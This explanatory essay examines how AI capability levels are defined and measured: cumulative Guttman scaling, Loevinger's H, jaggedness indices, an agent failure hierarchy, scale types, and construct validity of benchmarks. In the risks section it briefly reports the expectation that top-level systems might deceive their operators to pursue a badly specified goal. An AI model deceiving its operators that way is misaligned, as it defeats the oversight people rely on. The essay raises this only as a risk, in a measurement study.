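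SAE International's level for a driving automation feature is based on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. According to the standard, no set of tests could conclusively verify that level. A feature designed for Level 5 keeps that level even if it encounters a road it can't handle. A capability level for AI, however, depends on observed performance, so a system that fails enough tasks loses its level.

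### Risks and permissions

Unlike capabilities, risks don't accumulate from one level to the next. Morris and colleagues expect Expert AGI to bring economic disruption, as machines become good enough to replace people in one industry after another. But they also expect it to be less likely than Emerging or Competent AGI to do its tasks incorrectly. They think the most extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators to pursue a badly specified goal, are most likely to appear at the top two levels. Because some risks shrink as others grow, a regulator can't simply keep the old safeguards and add new ones.

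A more accurate system may still make more mistakes overall if people trust it with more tasks. A system that gets 10% of 1,000 tasks wrong makes 100 mistakes, while a better one that gets 1% of 20,000 tasks wrong makes 200. People may also check the better system's work less.

Being capable of a task doesn't give an agent permission to do it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil decides the two separately. Reviewers first rate an agent's capability from C1 to C5. This rating limits the agent's autonomy, which ranges from A1 to A5, so a C4 agent can have at most A4. The reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable and choose a lower autonomy level if it isn't. An agent that writes code may get more freedom than an equally capable one that sends commands to a chemical plant, because engineers can undo a change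 to code. The researchers compare this with an employee who could do a job alone but still needs approval. They expect most applications to stay at A1 to A3, even though they rate advanced coding agents at C4.

Some protections no longer apply when an agent is given more permission. At A3, a human must approve the agent's actions, or the company must be able to reverse them or limit the damage. At A4, the agent may take irreversible actions without asking, so a company that moves an agent from A3 to A4 has to replace the lost supervision with better goals and limits set in advance.

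The risk also depends on which abilities a system has, and a general level doesn't specify them. Morris and colleagues warn that a system could be dangerous if it acquired strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. A system that acquired the ethical reasoning first might have the same level.

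## Whether AI abilities arrive in the order of the levels

Percentile levels can be cumulative by definition, but OpenAI's stages are not, since a system could help with invention (stage 4) before it can reliably take actions (stage 3). AI systems may still gain these abilities in order, but only tests can show whether they do.

### Guttman's test

In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman developed a way to check whether a set of survey questions forms a cumulative scale. *MOOCs Meet Measurement Theory* (He et al., 2015) illustrates the idea with five skills: counting, adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. If these form a cumulative scale in that order, anyone who can divide can also do the other four. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, every person's record is a run of 1s followed by a run of 0s, such as 11100. A record of 11010 breaks this pattern because the person can multiply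 but not subtract.

The same check works for AI. The table below gives made-up results for six systems on five levels that resemble OpenAI's stages.

| System | 1. Converse | 2. Reason | 3. Act | 4. Invent | 5. Run an organisation | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
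| F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On a cumulative scale, a system with three passes has the record 11100. System D has three passes but fails level 3 and passes level 4, so two of the 30 results are misplaced. The *coefficient of reproducibility* is the share of results that one could predict correctly from the totals:

1 − 2/30 = 0.93

Researchers conventionally accept a scale if this figure is at least 0.90, a threshold that goes back to Guttman. However, they count errors in different ways, as Linacre (2000) points out in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*. Changing one result would make D's record fit the pattern, as either 11000 or 11110. Counting the fewest necessary changes therefore gives one error and a reproducibility of 0.97.

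### Allowing for chance

A high reproducibility can be almost meaningless, because it can occur even when test results are unrelated. Suppose 95% of systems pass an easy test, 5% pass a hard one, and those that pass the hard test are no more likely than others to pass the easy one. Only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of systems will then pass the hard test and fail the easy one, so reproducibility will be 0.998.

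The psychologist Jane Loevinger proposed a coefficient, *H*, that allows for this. It counts an error whenever a system fails a lower level and passes a higher one, and compares the total with the number expected if the levels were unrelated:

*H* = 1 − (observed errors / errors expected by chance)

In the table, two of the six systems fail level 3 and half pass level 4, so chance would produce 2 × 1/2 = 1 error for that pair. The expected errors for all ten pairs of levels add up to 3.17. The only observed error is D's, so *H* is 1 − 1/3.17, or 0.68. *H* is 1 when there are no errors and 0 when there are as many as chance would produce.

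| Results | Reproducibility | *H* |
|---|---|---|
| The six systems in the table | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Two unrelated tests, passed by 95% and 5% | 0.998 | 0 |
| Five systems with 11100 and one with 11010 | 0.93 | −5 |

The last row has the same reproducibility as the first, but in it the only system that can invent is also the only one that can't act. Its *H* is negative because it has more errors than the sixth of an error expected by chance.

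*Guttman error graphs* (Reichenheim, Moraes and Bastos, 2026) gives the cut points that the Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken suggested for *H*. A scale is poor below 0.3 and strong above 0.5. The six systems therefore form a strong scale overall, but *H* for levels 3 and 4 is zero, because the pair has one error and chance predicts one. So the table contains no evidence that systems learn to act before they learn to invent. Reichenheim and colleagues found something similar in a simulated questionnaire. Its overall *H* was well above 0.5, but one pair of questions had two-thirds as many errors as chance would produce. Anyone who tests an AI scale should therefore publish *H* for each pair of levels.

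*H* also depends on which tests and systems are included. Roskam, van den Wollenberg and Jansen criticise its sensitivity to properties of the set of questions that have nothing to do with whether the scale works. In simulations, Linacre found that the usual benchmarks for both coefficients imply a group of people whose abilities vary widely. A tester could probably get a high *H* for almost any AI scale by including a chatbot from 2019 and a leading model from 2026, because the newer model is better at nearly everything. Comparing systems of similar overall strength would be a much harder test of the order.

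Combining levels can also make a scale look better. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills in Typically Developing Infants and Children* combined tasks that had similar pass rates and counted an infant as passing if it passed either one. If a tester did this with levels 3 and 4, D's record would become 1110 and the error would disappear, but the tester could no longer tell which of the two abilities comes first.

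### What people find hard and what AI finds hard

Nobody appears to have published a table of this kind for OpenAI's stages, so the evidence on their order is less direct. Most of it is about whether AI systems master tasks in order of how hard people find them.

On average, AI abilities arrive in the order of the levels, as the success curves for ADeLe and METR's time horizons show, but there can still be many exceptions. Zhou and colleagues, who later built ADeLe, reported in 2024 that models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families did worse on tasks that people rated as harder. They also found no level of difficulty, however low, at which people could trust the models not to fail.

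Isolated failures don't necessarily upset the order of levels, because a level covers many tasks. A system that fails 5% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones is still better at the easy ones. The order breaks only if the failures are concentrated in one ability. *Mokken Scale Analysis* (van Schuur, 2003) describes treating results that don't fit a Guttman scale either as random noise or as systematic signs that the questions involve more than one ability. For AI, a tester can often tell these apart by running the same task many times, because a missing ability will keep producing failures and a random slip mostly won't recur.

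Some failures of recent models look systematic. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a web application for practising three chess endgames in which the player can checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, with a board and draggable pieces, but they usually included invalid positions, such as one where it is White's turn and Black is already in check. A novice programmer might struggle with the draggable pieces but would at least check that the app did what was asked. The models could have checked the positions with chess software that their code had already loaded. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may not make this particular mistake.

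They attribute such gaps to what companies train on and test. In their view, AI improves quickly at abilities with plentiful training data and benchmarks, and slowly at abilities that seldom show up in text, such as noticing that one's approach isn't working. If they are right, the order in which AI gains abilities depends partly on what companies can collect and score, and could change whenever companies find a way to train a new ability.

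A model can also be stronger in one ability than in a related one. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of 19 models for as many different ideas as they could produce on 155 scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. The score counted the ideas a model gave before one was incoherent or too similar to earlier ones. Scores correlated fairly strongly with those on a general creativity test (0.76), but the models ranked differently on the two. OpenAI's models did relatively better on general questions and Anthropic's on scientific ones.

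Mathur and colleagues also found that the number of ideas stronger models listed varied more from question to question. This is weaker evidence of unevenness than it seems. A model that averages 30 ideas per question has more room to vary than one that averages three, so the spread would increase somewhat even if models improved evenly.

The changes in ranking matter more, because they can make a cumulative scale impossible. In Anthropic's published results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 64.4% on a test of reading charts, while GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% and 71.0%. If the pass mark is 65% on both tests, Opus passes only the exam and Astra passes only the chart test. Whichever test a scale puts first, one model will have passed the higher level and failed the lower one. At a pass mark of 55%, both models pass both tests, so either order fits the results.

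### An index of unevenness

In their 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure how uneven a model is. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. The result, *z*, is how many standard deviations the model is above or below the average person. They cap it at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman result doesn't swamp the others. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of these values across *N* tasks:

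*J* = √((1/*N*) Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)²)

where *z̄* is their average. Their worked example uses a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | *z*, mathematics | *z*, visual puzzles | Average | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, and it is less uneven because it improved more on the puzzles. With only two tasks, *J* is half the gap between their scores, and Morris and colleagues present the figures as an illustration. The human groups also differ between the tasks. The human mathematics scores come from competitors, whom the researchers treat as experts, so a comparison with ordinary adults would probably put the models further ahead in mathematics and make both models look more jagged.

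A model with a *J* of zero would be equally far above or below the human average on every task. It would therefore tend to succeed where people succeed and struggle where they struggle, which is the pattern a scale in human order relies on. A high *J* doesn't show that the order is reversed, because a model could get the same *J* by being exceptionally good at the things people find easy. The separate *z* values are needed to identify which abilities are out of order.

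### A hierarchy drawn from failures

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* is the most direct attempt to find an order in the abilities of AI agents. Researchers at Surge AI built a simulated online shop for computer parts, with databases of customers, products, orders and support tickets. People with experience in customer support designed 150 tasks, from counting a month's refunds to finding the cheapest fix for an order with incompatible parts. Each model received the same instructions and tools, and could use the tools without limit. A language model graded the results using detailed rubrics that people had written. The researchers then sorted the failures by type and arranged the types in five levels.

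| Level | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Tool use | Entering "gold", a loyalty tier, as a customer's ID number |
| 2. Planning | Searching for orders by product name without first looking up the product's ID |
| 3. Adaptability | Reporting that the shop doesn't stock a brand because a search for "Vortex Labs" found nothing, when the database has "VortexLabs" |
| 4. Groundedness | Searching for orders from 2024 after being told that the year is 2025 |
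| 5. Common sense | Not recognising a refund request as a return, although the customer mentions that the package has arrived |

The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 61% of the tasks in December 2025. Weaker models failed mostly at levels 1 and 2, while stronger ones failed mostly at levels 4 and 5. This supports the idea that agents gain these abilities in roughly the order of the levels. The researchers think this order can help developers decide what to work on, but they caution that development isn't strictly linear, since the abilities overlap and can improve together.

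The study does not yet test the order, because the researchers derived the levels from the same failures that the levels describe and had not counted how many failures fell at each level. The tasks also make it hard to see whether a weak model has the higher abilities. For example, a model that can't retrieve the support tickets never gets to decide which of them are returns. Part of the order therefore comes from the sequence of steps in the task, as in Tutz's example of a calculation in several steps.

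A better test would measure each ability separately. Testers could give a weak model the tickets and ask only which ones are returns. If it answered correctly, it would have passed a level 5 task while failing at level 1. If weak models consistently got such questions wrong, the hierarchy would have much better support. Either way, testers could record each model's results and calculate *H*.

AI abilities also arrive in quite a different order from human ones. Most new employees would realise on their first day that someone who writes "My name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim" is telling them who she is. GPT-5 took the message as a request to change the name on the account. The same employees might need weeks to learn the shop's databases, which strong models use with little trouble.

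### Open problems and freelance work

In 2026 AI systems solved several open problems in mathematics, including the one about the Navier–Stokes equations. That November, Anthropic's new model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index at its high effort setting, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The index measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Together, these results seem to show that AI can now make mathematical discoveries but can't do most freelance jobs.

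The two results describe the state of the field, since no single system has shown both. The Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal OpenAI model that has no published index score. That model might be much better at freelance work than Fable 5.2, or worse.

A near-perfect score in very hard mathematics doesn't guarantee that a system can complete paid work that professionals do routinely. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 41.3% on the index. These percentages have no common unit, so the size of the gap between them means little. The index's freelance projects also aren't easy, since most professionals would fail at projects outside their own field too.

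One reason may be that projects have many steps. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, will finish only 0.98⁵⁰ = 36% of projects with 50 steps. People are often less reliable than that on a single step, but they notice their mistakes and fix them. Mineault and colleagues estimate from METR's data that models since GPT-4 do somewhat better on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict, but that people exceed that prediction by far more.

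Whether Astra breaks the order of OpenAI's stages depends on the pass marks. Its part in checking the Navier–Stokes proof might count as helping with invention, which would pass the fourth stage. Assuming that Astra also passes the first two stages and fails the last, only the third stage, "agent", is left to settle. If an agent had to complete half of the freelance projects, Astra would fail that stage and its record would be 11010, which breaks the order. If a fifth were enough, its record would be 11110, which fits the scale.

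The gap may also be temporary. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects. If agents keep improving at the rate they have since then, they could soon complete most of them. A table of the latest systems would then show only passes in both columns and no longer show which ability came first, so testers need to keep the results of older systems.

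### Which order to use

If the human order doesn't hold for AI, one option is to order the levels by how hard they are for AI. Surge AI's hierarchy does roughly this, which helps developers see what a model is likely to get wrong next. But it assumes that the same things are hard for all AI systems. Van Schuur shows that when questions differ in how sharply they separate stronger people from weaker ones, the order of difficulty is different for strong and weak people. The order could also differ between AI models, especially when companies train them differently.

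The order can also change quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A scale that ranked this as an advanced ability would then have needed revising.

An order drawn from past results will also fit those results better than it fits new ones. A study by He and colleagues shows how easily one can produce a good fit. They wanted to measure students' skills from the topics they discussed in the forums of three online courses. An ordinary topic-finding method gave a reproducibility of about 0.60. Changing the method to favour topics that formed a Guttman scale raised it to nearly 1. This is a legitimate way to build a scale, and they then tested the topics on students whose posts they had held back. An AI scale would need the same check on models released after its designers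 had fixed the order.

Another option is to publish a profile of each system's abilities instead of a single order. Stumme, Dürrschnabel and Hanika (2023), in *Towards Ordinal Data Science*, point out that many things can be ordered in some respects but not ranked in a single line, such as trains when one is cheaper and another faster. The same is true of AI systems with different strengths. A profile avoids inventing a ranking where none exists, but it often leaves systems unranked. If two equally strong systems were compared on ten unrelated abilities, the chance that one of them was better at all ten would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 512.

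A profile can also hide unevenness, because its rating for each ability is an average. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) emphasises that a model may answer one question correctly and then get a very similar one wrong, even if only the wording has changed slightly. Such a model can be very good on average but hard to use, because people can't tell when to rely on it. Morris and colleagues still recommend profiles, but accept that profiles might confuse some users.

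The remaining option is to keep the human order even though AI systems don't follow it. People expect someone who can do advanced mathematics to manage simple arithmetic, and they tend to expect the same of machines. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see a model excel at one thing may overestimate how well it does everything else. A scale in human order can show where that expectation fails, whereas one in AI order would hide the failure by moving the missing ability to a higher level.

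The best choice for most users is probably to keep the levels in the human order and report the result for each one. System D would be "11010", or "can converse, reason and invent, but can't yet act reliably". This profile takes hardly more space than a single level, and nobody has to choose between the highest-rung and nothing-missing rules. A single number is enough only for sets of levels where tests on new systems keep finding very few misplaced results.

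AI abilities might fit the human order better in future. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether unevenness is fundamental to AI or only a result of comparing it with people. Morris and colleagues expect the unevenness to last, but acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself any ability it lacked. Such a system would pass every level, so its results would fit the scale whatever order the levels were in.

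## What kind of number a level is

Even when levels have a fixed order, their numbers may not show how far apart the levels are. Level 4 is above Level 2, but it may not be twice as high. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by the kind of information their numbers carry.

| Type | Example | What one may claim | Changes of number that lose nothing |
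|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on players' shirts | "These are different players" | Any swap that keeps the numbers distinct |
| Ordinal | The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, from 1 to 10 | "This is harder than that" | Any new numbers in the same order |
| Interval | Celsius | "It warmed up as much today as yesterday" | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant |
| Ratio | Kelvin, length, duration | "This is twice as long as that" | Multiplying by a positive number |

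The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60°C isn't twice as hot as one at 30°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale doesn't mean an absence of temperature. In kelvins the two temperatures are about 333 and 303, so the first is only about 10% higher.

The last column provides a test. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), Stevens thought people should use only statistics that stay the same when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another.

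### Relabelling the Levels of AGI

The Levels of AGI form an ordinal scale. Their conditions rank systems but don't set the distance between levels, so Morris and colleagues could just as well have numbered Levels 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

Suppose a specialist system is at Level 5 in mathematics, Level 3 in writing and Level 1 in learning, while an all-rounder is at Level 3 in all three. Both average 3, but this tie depends on how the levels are numbered. If the top level were labelled 10 instead of 5, the specialist would have the higher average, even though neither system's abilities had changed.

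| Labels for Levels 1 to 5 | Specialist's average | All-rounder's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 7 | 4 |
| 1, 10, 11, 12, 13 | 8.3 | 11 |

The same two systems tie under one set of labels, while the specialist wins under another and the all-rounder wins under the third. Under all three sets, the specialist is ahead in mathematics and behind in learning.

Claims about distance have the same problem. Someone who thinks AGI begins at Level 4 might describe a Level 2 system as "halfway to AGI". Under the second set of labels, the same system is labelled 2 and AGI is labelled 8, so the system is a quarter of the way there.

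Medians keep their order under relabelling, and so do counts such as "Expert or better on eight of ten abilities". However, Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that using Stevens's types as rules for statistics ignores decades of progress in data analysis. An average of levels might predict something useful, such as which systems finish a certain job. That would be a good reason to use it for that purpose, but it wouldn't make the steps between levels equal.

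The type of scale also depends on what the number is supposed to measure. A system at the 90th percentile beats twice as many people as one at the 45th, and a four-hour time horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one, since time has a ratio scale. The first system isn't necessarily twice as able in either case.

### A percentage of what?

GPT-5's score of 57% in *A Definition of AGI* is a percentage of the points on a list of abilities. As a count of points, it is more than double GPT-4's 27%. But it isn't a percentage of human intelligence, or of the work needed to build AGI. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a 1959 table by Stevens that classifies raw test scores as ordinal, along with the hardness of minerals.

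Calculating an arrival date from such scores assumes that every point takes the same effort. OpenAI's models gained 30 points in about two and a half years, so at that pace the remaining 43 would take about three and a half more. But ten of the missing points are for long-term memory storage, where neither model scored anything, so past progress is a poor guide to how long those will take.

On a single test, too, equal gains in percentage score can be unequal gains in ability. Under the Rasch model that PISA's levels illustrated, going from 50% to 60% on a test whose questions are all equally hard takes a 0.41-logit gain in ability, while going from 85% to 95% takes 1.21 logits, about three times as much. Converting percentages into logits corrects for this, provided that a logit is a real unit of ability.

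### ADeLe's claim to a ratio scale

Zhou and colleagues designed ADeLe's demand levels to be ratio scales rather than just rankings. On these scales, zero means that a task makes no demand, the steps are comparable throughout, and a question at level 6 is meant to demand twice as much as one at level 3. They argue that a true zero makes more sense for AI than for people, because no person has zero ability but a machine can have zero computing power.

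They acknowledge that the rubrics only put examples in order, from 0 to 5, and that raters assign only whole numbers. The levels are supposed to be more than ranks because of the base-10 rule of thumb for how rare success is among people.

Zhou and colleagues also explain "twice" using success curves, saying that doubling the demand halves the log-odds of a correct answer. This isn't true of the standard curve, whose log-odds are the steepness times the difference between ability and demand. For a system with an ability of 4 and a steepness of 1, the log-odds are 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4. Halving would give 1.5 at level 2 and 0.75 at level 4. If each doubling of demand halved the log-odds, they would never reach zero, so the chance of success would never fall to 50%. But ADeLe defines a system's ability as the demand level at which its chance of success is 50%.

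The curve also cannot show where the true zero is. Adding 10 to every ability and every demand changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the difference between ability and demand.

The rarity of success among people is a better basis for claiming that one level is twice another. If everyone succeeds at level 0 and each further level makes success ten times rarer, one person in a thousand succeeds at level 3 and one in a million at level 6. Level 6 is then twice level 3 in the sense that success has become a thousand times rarer twice instead of once. Using a factor other than ten would multiply every level by the same number, just as switching from feet to metres does for lengths.

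The different bases that Romero and colleagues fitted, such as 32 for volume and 5.1 for knowledge, imply that the scales have different units. Each can still be a ratio scale, but level 4 in knowledge is not necessarily higher than level 3 in volume, just as four feet is not longer than three metres.

To confirm that a scale is a ratio scale in this sense, testers would have to find that almost everyone succeeds at level 0 and that success becomes rarer by the same factor at every step. If the factor were constant but the zero were in the wrong place, it would be an interval scale, like Celsius. If the factor varied, the levels would give only an order.

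The fitted lines suggest that the zeros are in the wrong place. Extended downwards, the line for knowledge reaches 100% success at about level −0.4, and the line for volume at about level 0.7. Measured from those points, level 4 is about 1.8 times level 2 in knowledge and about 2.5 times in volume. These figures are rough because the lines depend on language models' estimates of what the world's population can do, but they don't support the claim that level 4 is exactly twice level 2. For now, it is safer to treat ADeLe's levels as ordinal, and as evenly spaced only where new data from people confirm it.

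### Michell's objection

Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, doubts that even the best psychological tests have justified units. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) argues that scientists have to show that an attribute is a quantity before they can build instruments to estimate how much of it someone has. In Michell's view, psychologists skipped the first step. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) calls the science of psychological testing "pathological" because its practitioners accept that abilities are quantities without seriously testing this, and hardly notice that they are making an assumption.

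The levels of a quantity can be added as well as ordered. For example, one length can be the sum of two others. Results can be perfectly ordered without fitting any such quantity, as these made-up success rates show.

| System | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| B | 55% | 45% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 35% | 20% |

A beats B and B beats C on every question, and all three systems find the questions harder from left to right. Now suppose that success depends only on ability minus difficulty, whatever the shape of the curve:

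1. A does better on question 2 than B does on question 1, so the gap in ability between A and B must be larger than the gap in difficulty between questions 1 and 2.
2. B does better on question 3 than C does on question 2, so the gap between B and C must be larger than the gap between questions 2 and 3.
3. Adding these gaps together, A should do better on question 3 than C does on question 1. But A scores 45% and C scores 50%.

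No set of abilities and difficulties can produce this table. This check is called double cancellation. Michell recommends tests of this kind because they compare a stronger test-taker on a harder question with a weaker one on an easier question, where knowing the order alone isn't enough to predict who does better.

The check should be easier to run on AI systems than on people, because a tester can give a model the same question many times with no memory carried over from earlier attempts. Telling 45% from 50% with reasonable confidence would still take roughly 800 runs of each combination.

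Michell considers even this second best. A convincing case would need a theory of why one question requires, say, twice as much ability as another. Michell also finds it suspicious that the Rasch model derives its distances from chance errors. Without such errors, everyone's results would fit Guttman's pattern, which reveals only an order. A more precise test would therefore give less information about distances. Michell compares this to an astronomer who sees planets through a haze but can't find them once it clears.

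*Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (Borsboom and Mellenbergh, 2004) replies to an earlier version of the argument. It points out that item response models, which include the Rasch model, make predictions that researchers routinely test and often reject. These tests can't isolate the assumption that ability is a quantity, because they also assume that the questions measure a single ability and that the curve has a certain shape. But scientists in every field test hypotheses in combination.

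They also say that an ability could fail double cancellation and still be a quantity. A badly written question might lead the cleverest people to look for a more complicated answer than the tester wants, and their wrong answers could violate double cancellation even if intelligence were as much a quantity as length.

Michell answers that test makers usually throw out the questions that don't fit the models, so a good fit is weak evidence. This seems right, and it applies to AI benchmarks whose designers select questions in the same way. But he is objecting to how people build tests, not to the models, and researchers could answer much of the objection by settling on the questions in advance and checking the fit on systems released later.

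### The example of temperature

Another reply comes from the history of temperature, where useful scales came before the theory that explained them. Larroulet Philippi makes this reply in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, drawing on work by the philosopher Hasok Chang. Early instruments called thermoscopes showed only whether one thing was hotter than another, while thermometers show how much hotter it is. According to *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011), Joseph Black's work around 1760 made it possible to distinguish the two instruments.

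In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water. On a scale from 0 for melting ice to 80 for boiling water, equal amounts of water at 0 and 80 should mix to 40. His mercury thermometer read 38.6. Assuming that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, this meant that mercury expanded fairly evenly. De Luc and others improved their instruments and assumptions together, without a modern theory of temperature, which came in the following century.

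Researchers can likewise treat "reasoning ability is a quantity" as a working hypothesis. Michell responds that temperature turned out to be a quantity, but other things that come in degrees may not be. Larroulet Philippi concludes that Michell hasn't refuted the optimists, but that they now have to build and test quantitative theories, which many critics say they aren't doing.

AI researchers would need something like De Luc's mixtures. For example, they could build two reasoning tests from different kinds of question and check whether both give the same relative sizes for the gaps between successive models. If independent tests kept giving the same relative gaps, as well as the same ranking, it would be reasonable to treat the steps as real distances even without a full theory.

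### When neither system ranks higher

When an attribute combines several separate abilities, it can be impossible even to rank everyone on it. In later work, Michell used a scale of older people's independence, based on tasks such as climbing stairs and bathing, as an example of an attribute that has an order but no distances. Larroulet Philippi objects that if independence is just the set of things a person can do, it may not have a complete order either. If one person can climb stairs but not bathe alone, and another can bathe alone but not climb stairs, neither is more independent than the other, and they aren't equally independent.

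The specialist and the all-rounder are in the same position. The table adds an older model for comparison.

| System | Mathematics | Writing | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| All-rounder | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Older model | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Both newer systems rank above the older one under any relabelling, because each is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Neither newer system ranks above the other, so the ranking is a *partial order*, in which only some pairs are ranked. Stevens's ordinal scales covered only complete orders, and Stumme and colleagues propose extending the idea to partial ones.

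A partial order can still narrow a choice. Someone choosing among the three systems can drop the older model and decide between the other two. These are the *Pareto optima*, the options that no other option beats in this way. But if the older model turned out to recognise speech better than both newer ones, it would no longer rank below either.

An honest report on these systems would give all nine levels and say that both newer systems rank above the older model on the abilities tested. It would also say that the specialist is better at mathematics, the all-rounder is better at learning, and neither is better overall. If the publisher also wanted a single ranking, the report would have to include the labels and weights used to produce it, since different ones could reverse the result.

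## Whether the tests measure the ability a level names

Suppose the judges in the cooking contest had marked written recipes instead of food. They could still have ranked everyone, and the scores might have had equal steps, but someone who writes good recipes and cooks badly could have reached the Expert level. Such a contest lacks *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. The *construct* is the ability itself, such as cooking or reasoning, which testers can't observe directly and must infer from scores.

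### Construct validity

A test can fall short because its tasks don't cover the ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A language model's score therefore doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. This matters less for students, because a student who can solve AIME problems can almost certainly multiply large numbers too, only slowly.

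The score may also depend on something other than the ability. GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, is meant to test multi-step mathematical reasoning. But a model also has to understand the text and do the arithmetic, and it gets no credit if it reasons correctly but multiplies wrongly. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression, such as 17 × 24, which the scoring program then evaluates. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed also require a structured answer format, which some models get wrong even when the answer itself is correct.

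Finally, a test score may not predict performance outside the test. People who pass the bar exam can usually be trusted not to invent court cases, although the exam hardly tests this. The same can't safely be assumed of a language model that passes. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) mentions three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI had generated. The incident shows a kind of failure that the exam wasn't built to catch, though one incident doesn't show how well exam scores predict legal work.

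Bean and colleagues seem to have done the largest recent review of benchmark validity. A team of 29 experts examined 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
| Compared models with people | 32% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16% |
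| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. The 53% figure includes all designers who offered any evidence, convincing or not. When two reviewers coded the same benchmark, their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review left out tests that companies release without a conference paper, including many of those in product announcements.

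Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by rating benchmark questions on ADeLe's 18 scales. Many benchmarks lacked questions at some levels of the ability they were supposed to measure, or also required other abilities.

Designers often defend a new test by showing that models with high scores on it also do well on older tests. Sühr and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence, because scores on all the tests might reflect how much computing went into training. To show that a test measures reasoning in particular, its designers would need to find that it predicts success more accurately at work that needs reasoning than at work that doesn't.

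### Equal ability, different scores

A test can be valid for people and still give a misleading comparison between people and machines. The comparison requires *measurement invariance*, meaning that test scores relate to the underlying ability in the same way in both groups. Psychologists usually check this between groups of people, such as native speakers and language learners taking the same mathematics test.

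The simplest model of a test item is

expected score = intercept + loading × ability

The *intercept* is the expected score at zero ability, and the *loading* is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. A person's actual score also includes random error. If people and machines have different intercepts or loadings, equally able members of the two groups will get different scores on average. In the made-up example below, one group of models has a higher intercept than people, perhaps because the question's wording reveals part of the answer to a model trained on enough similar text. The other group also has a lower loading, so its scores depend less on the ability.

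| Ability | People: 20 + 6 × ability | Models with a higher intercept: 40 + 6 × ability | Models with a lower loading: 35 + 3 × ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 52 | 41 |
| 5 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 8 | 68 | 88 | 59 |

A model in the third column that scores 70 has an ability of 5, while a person would need an ability of 8.3 to get the same score. A percentile based on that score would rank the model above many people with more ability. In the last column, percentiles would be too high for weak models and too low for strong ones.

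A test can be invariant even if the groups have different averages, since a less able group should get lower scores on a fair test. But this makes some unfairness impossible to detect from the scores alone. If models had the same 20-point advantage on every question, their results would be indistinguishable from those of a more able group. Statistical checks can only find questions that behave differently from the rest of the test, so detecting a general advantage requires evidence from outside the test, such as performance in real work.

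### The argument against giving AI human tests

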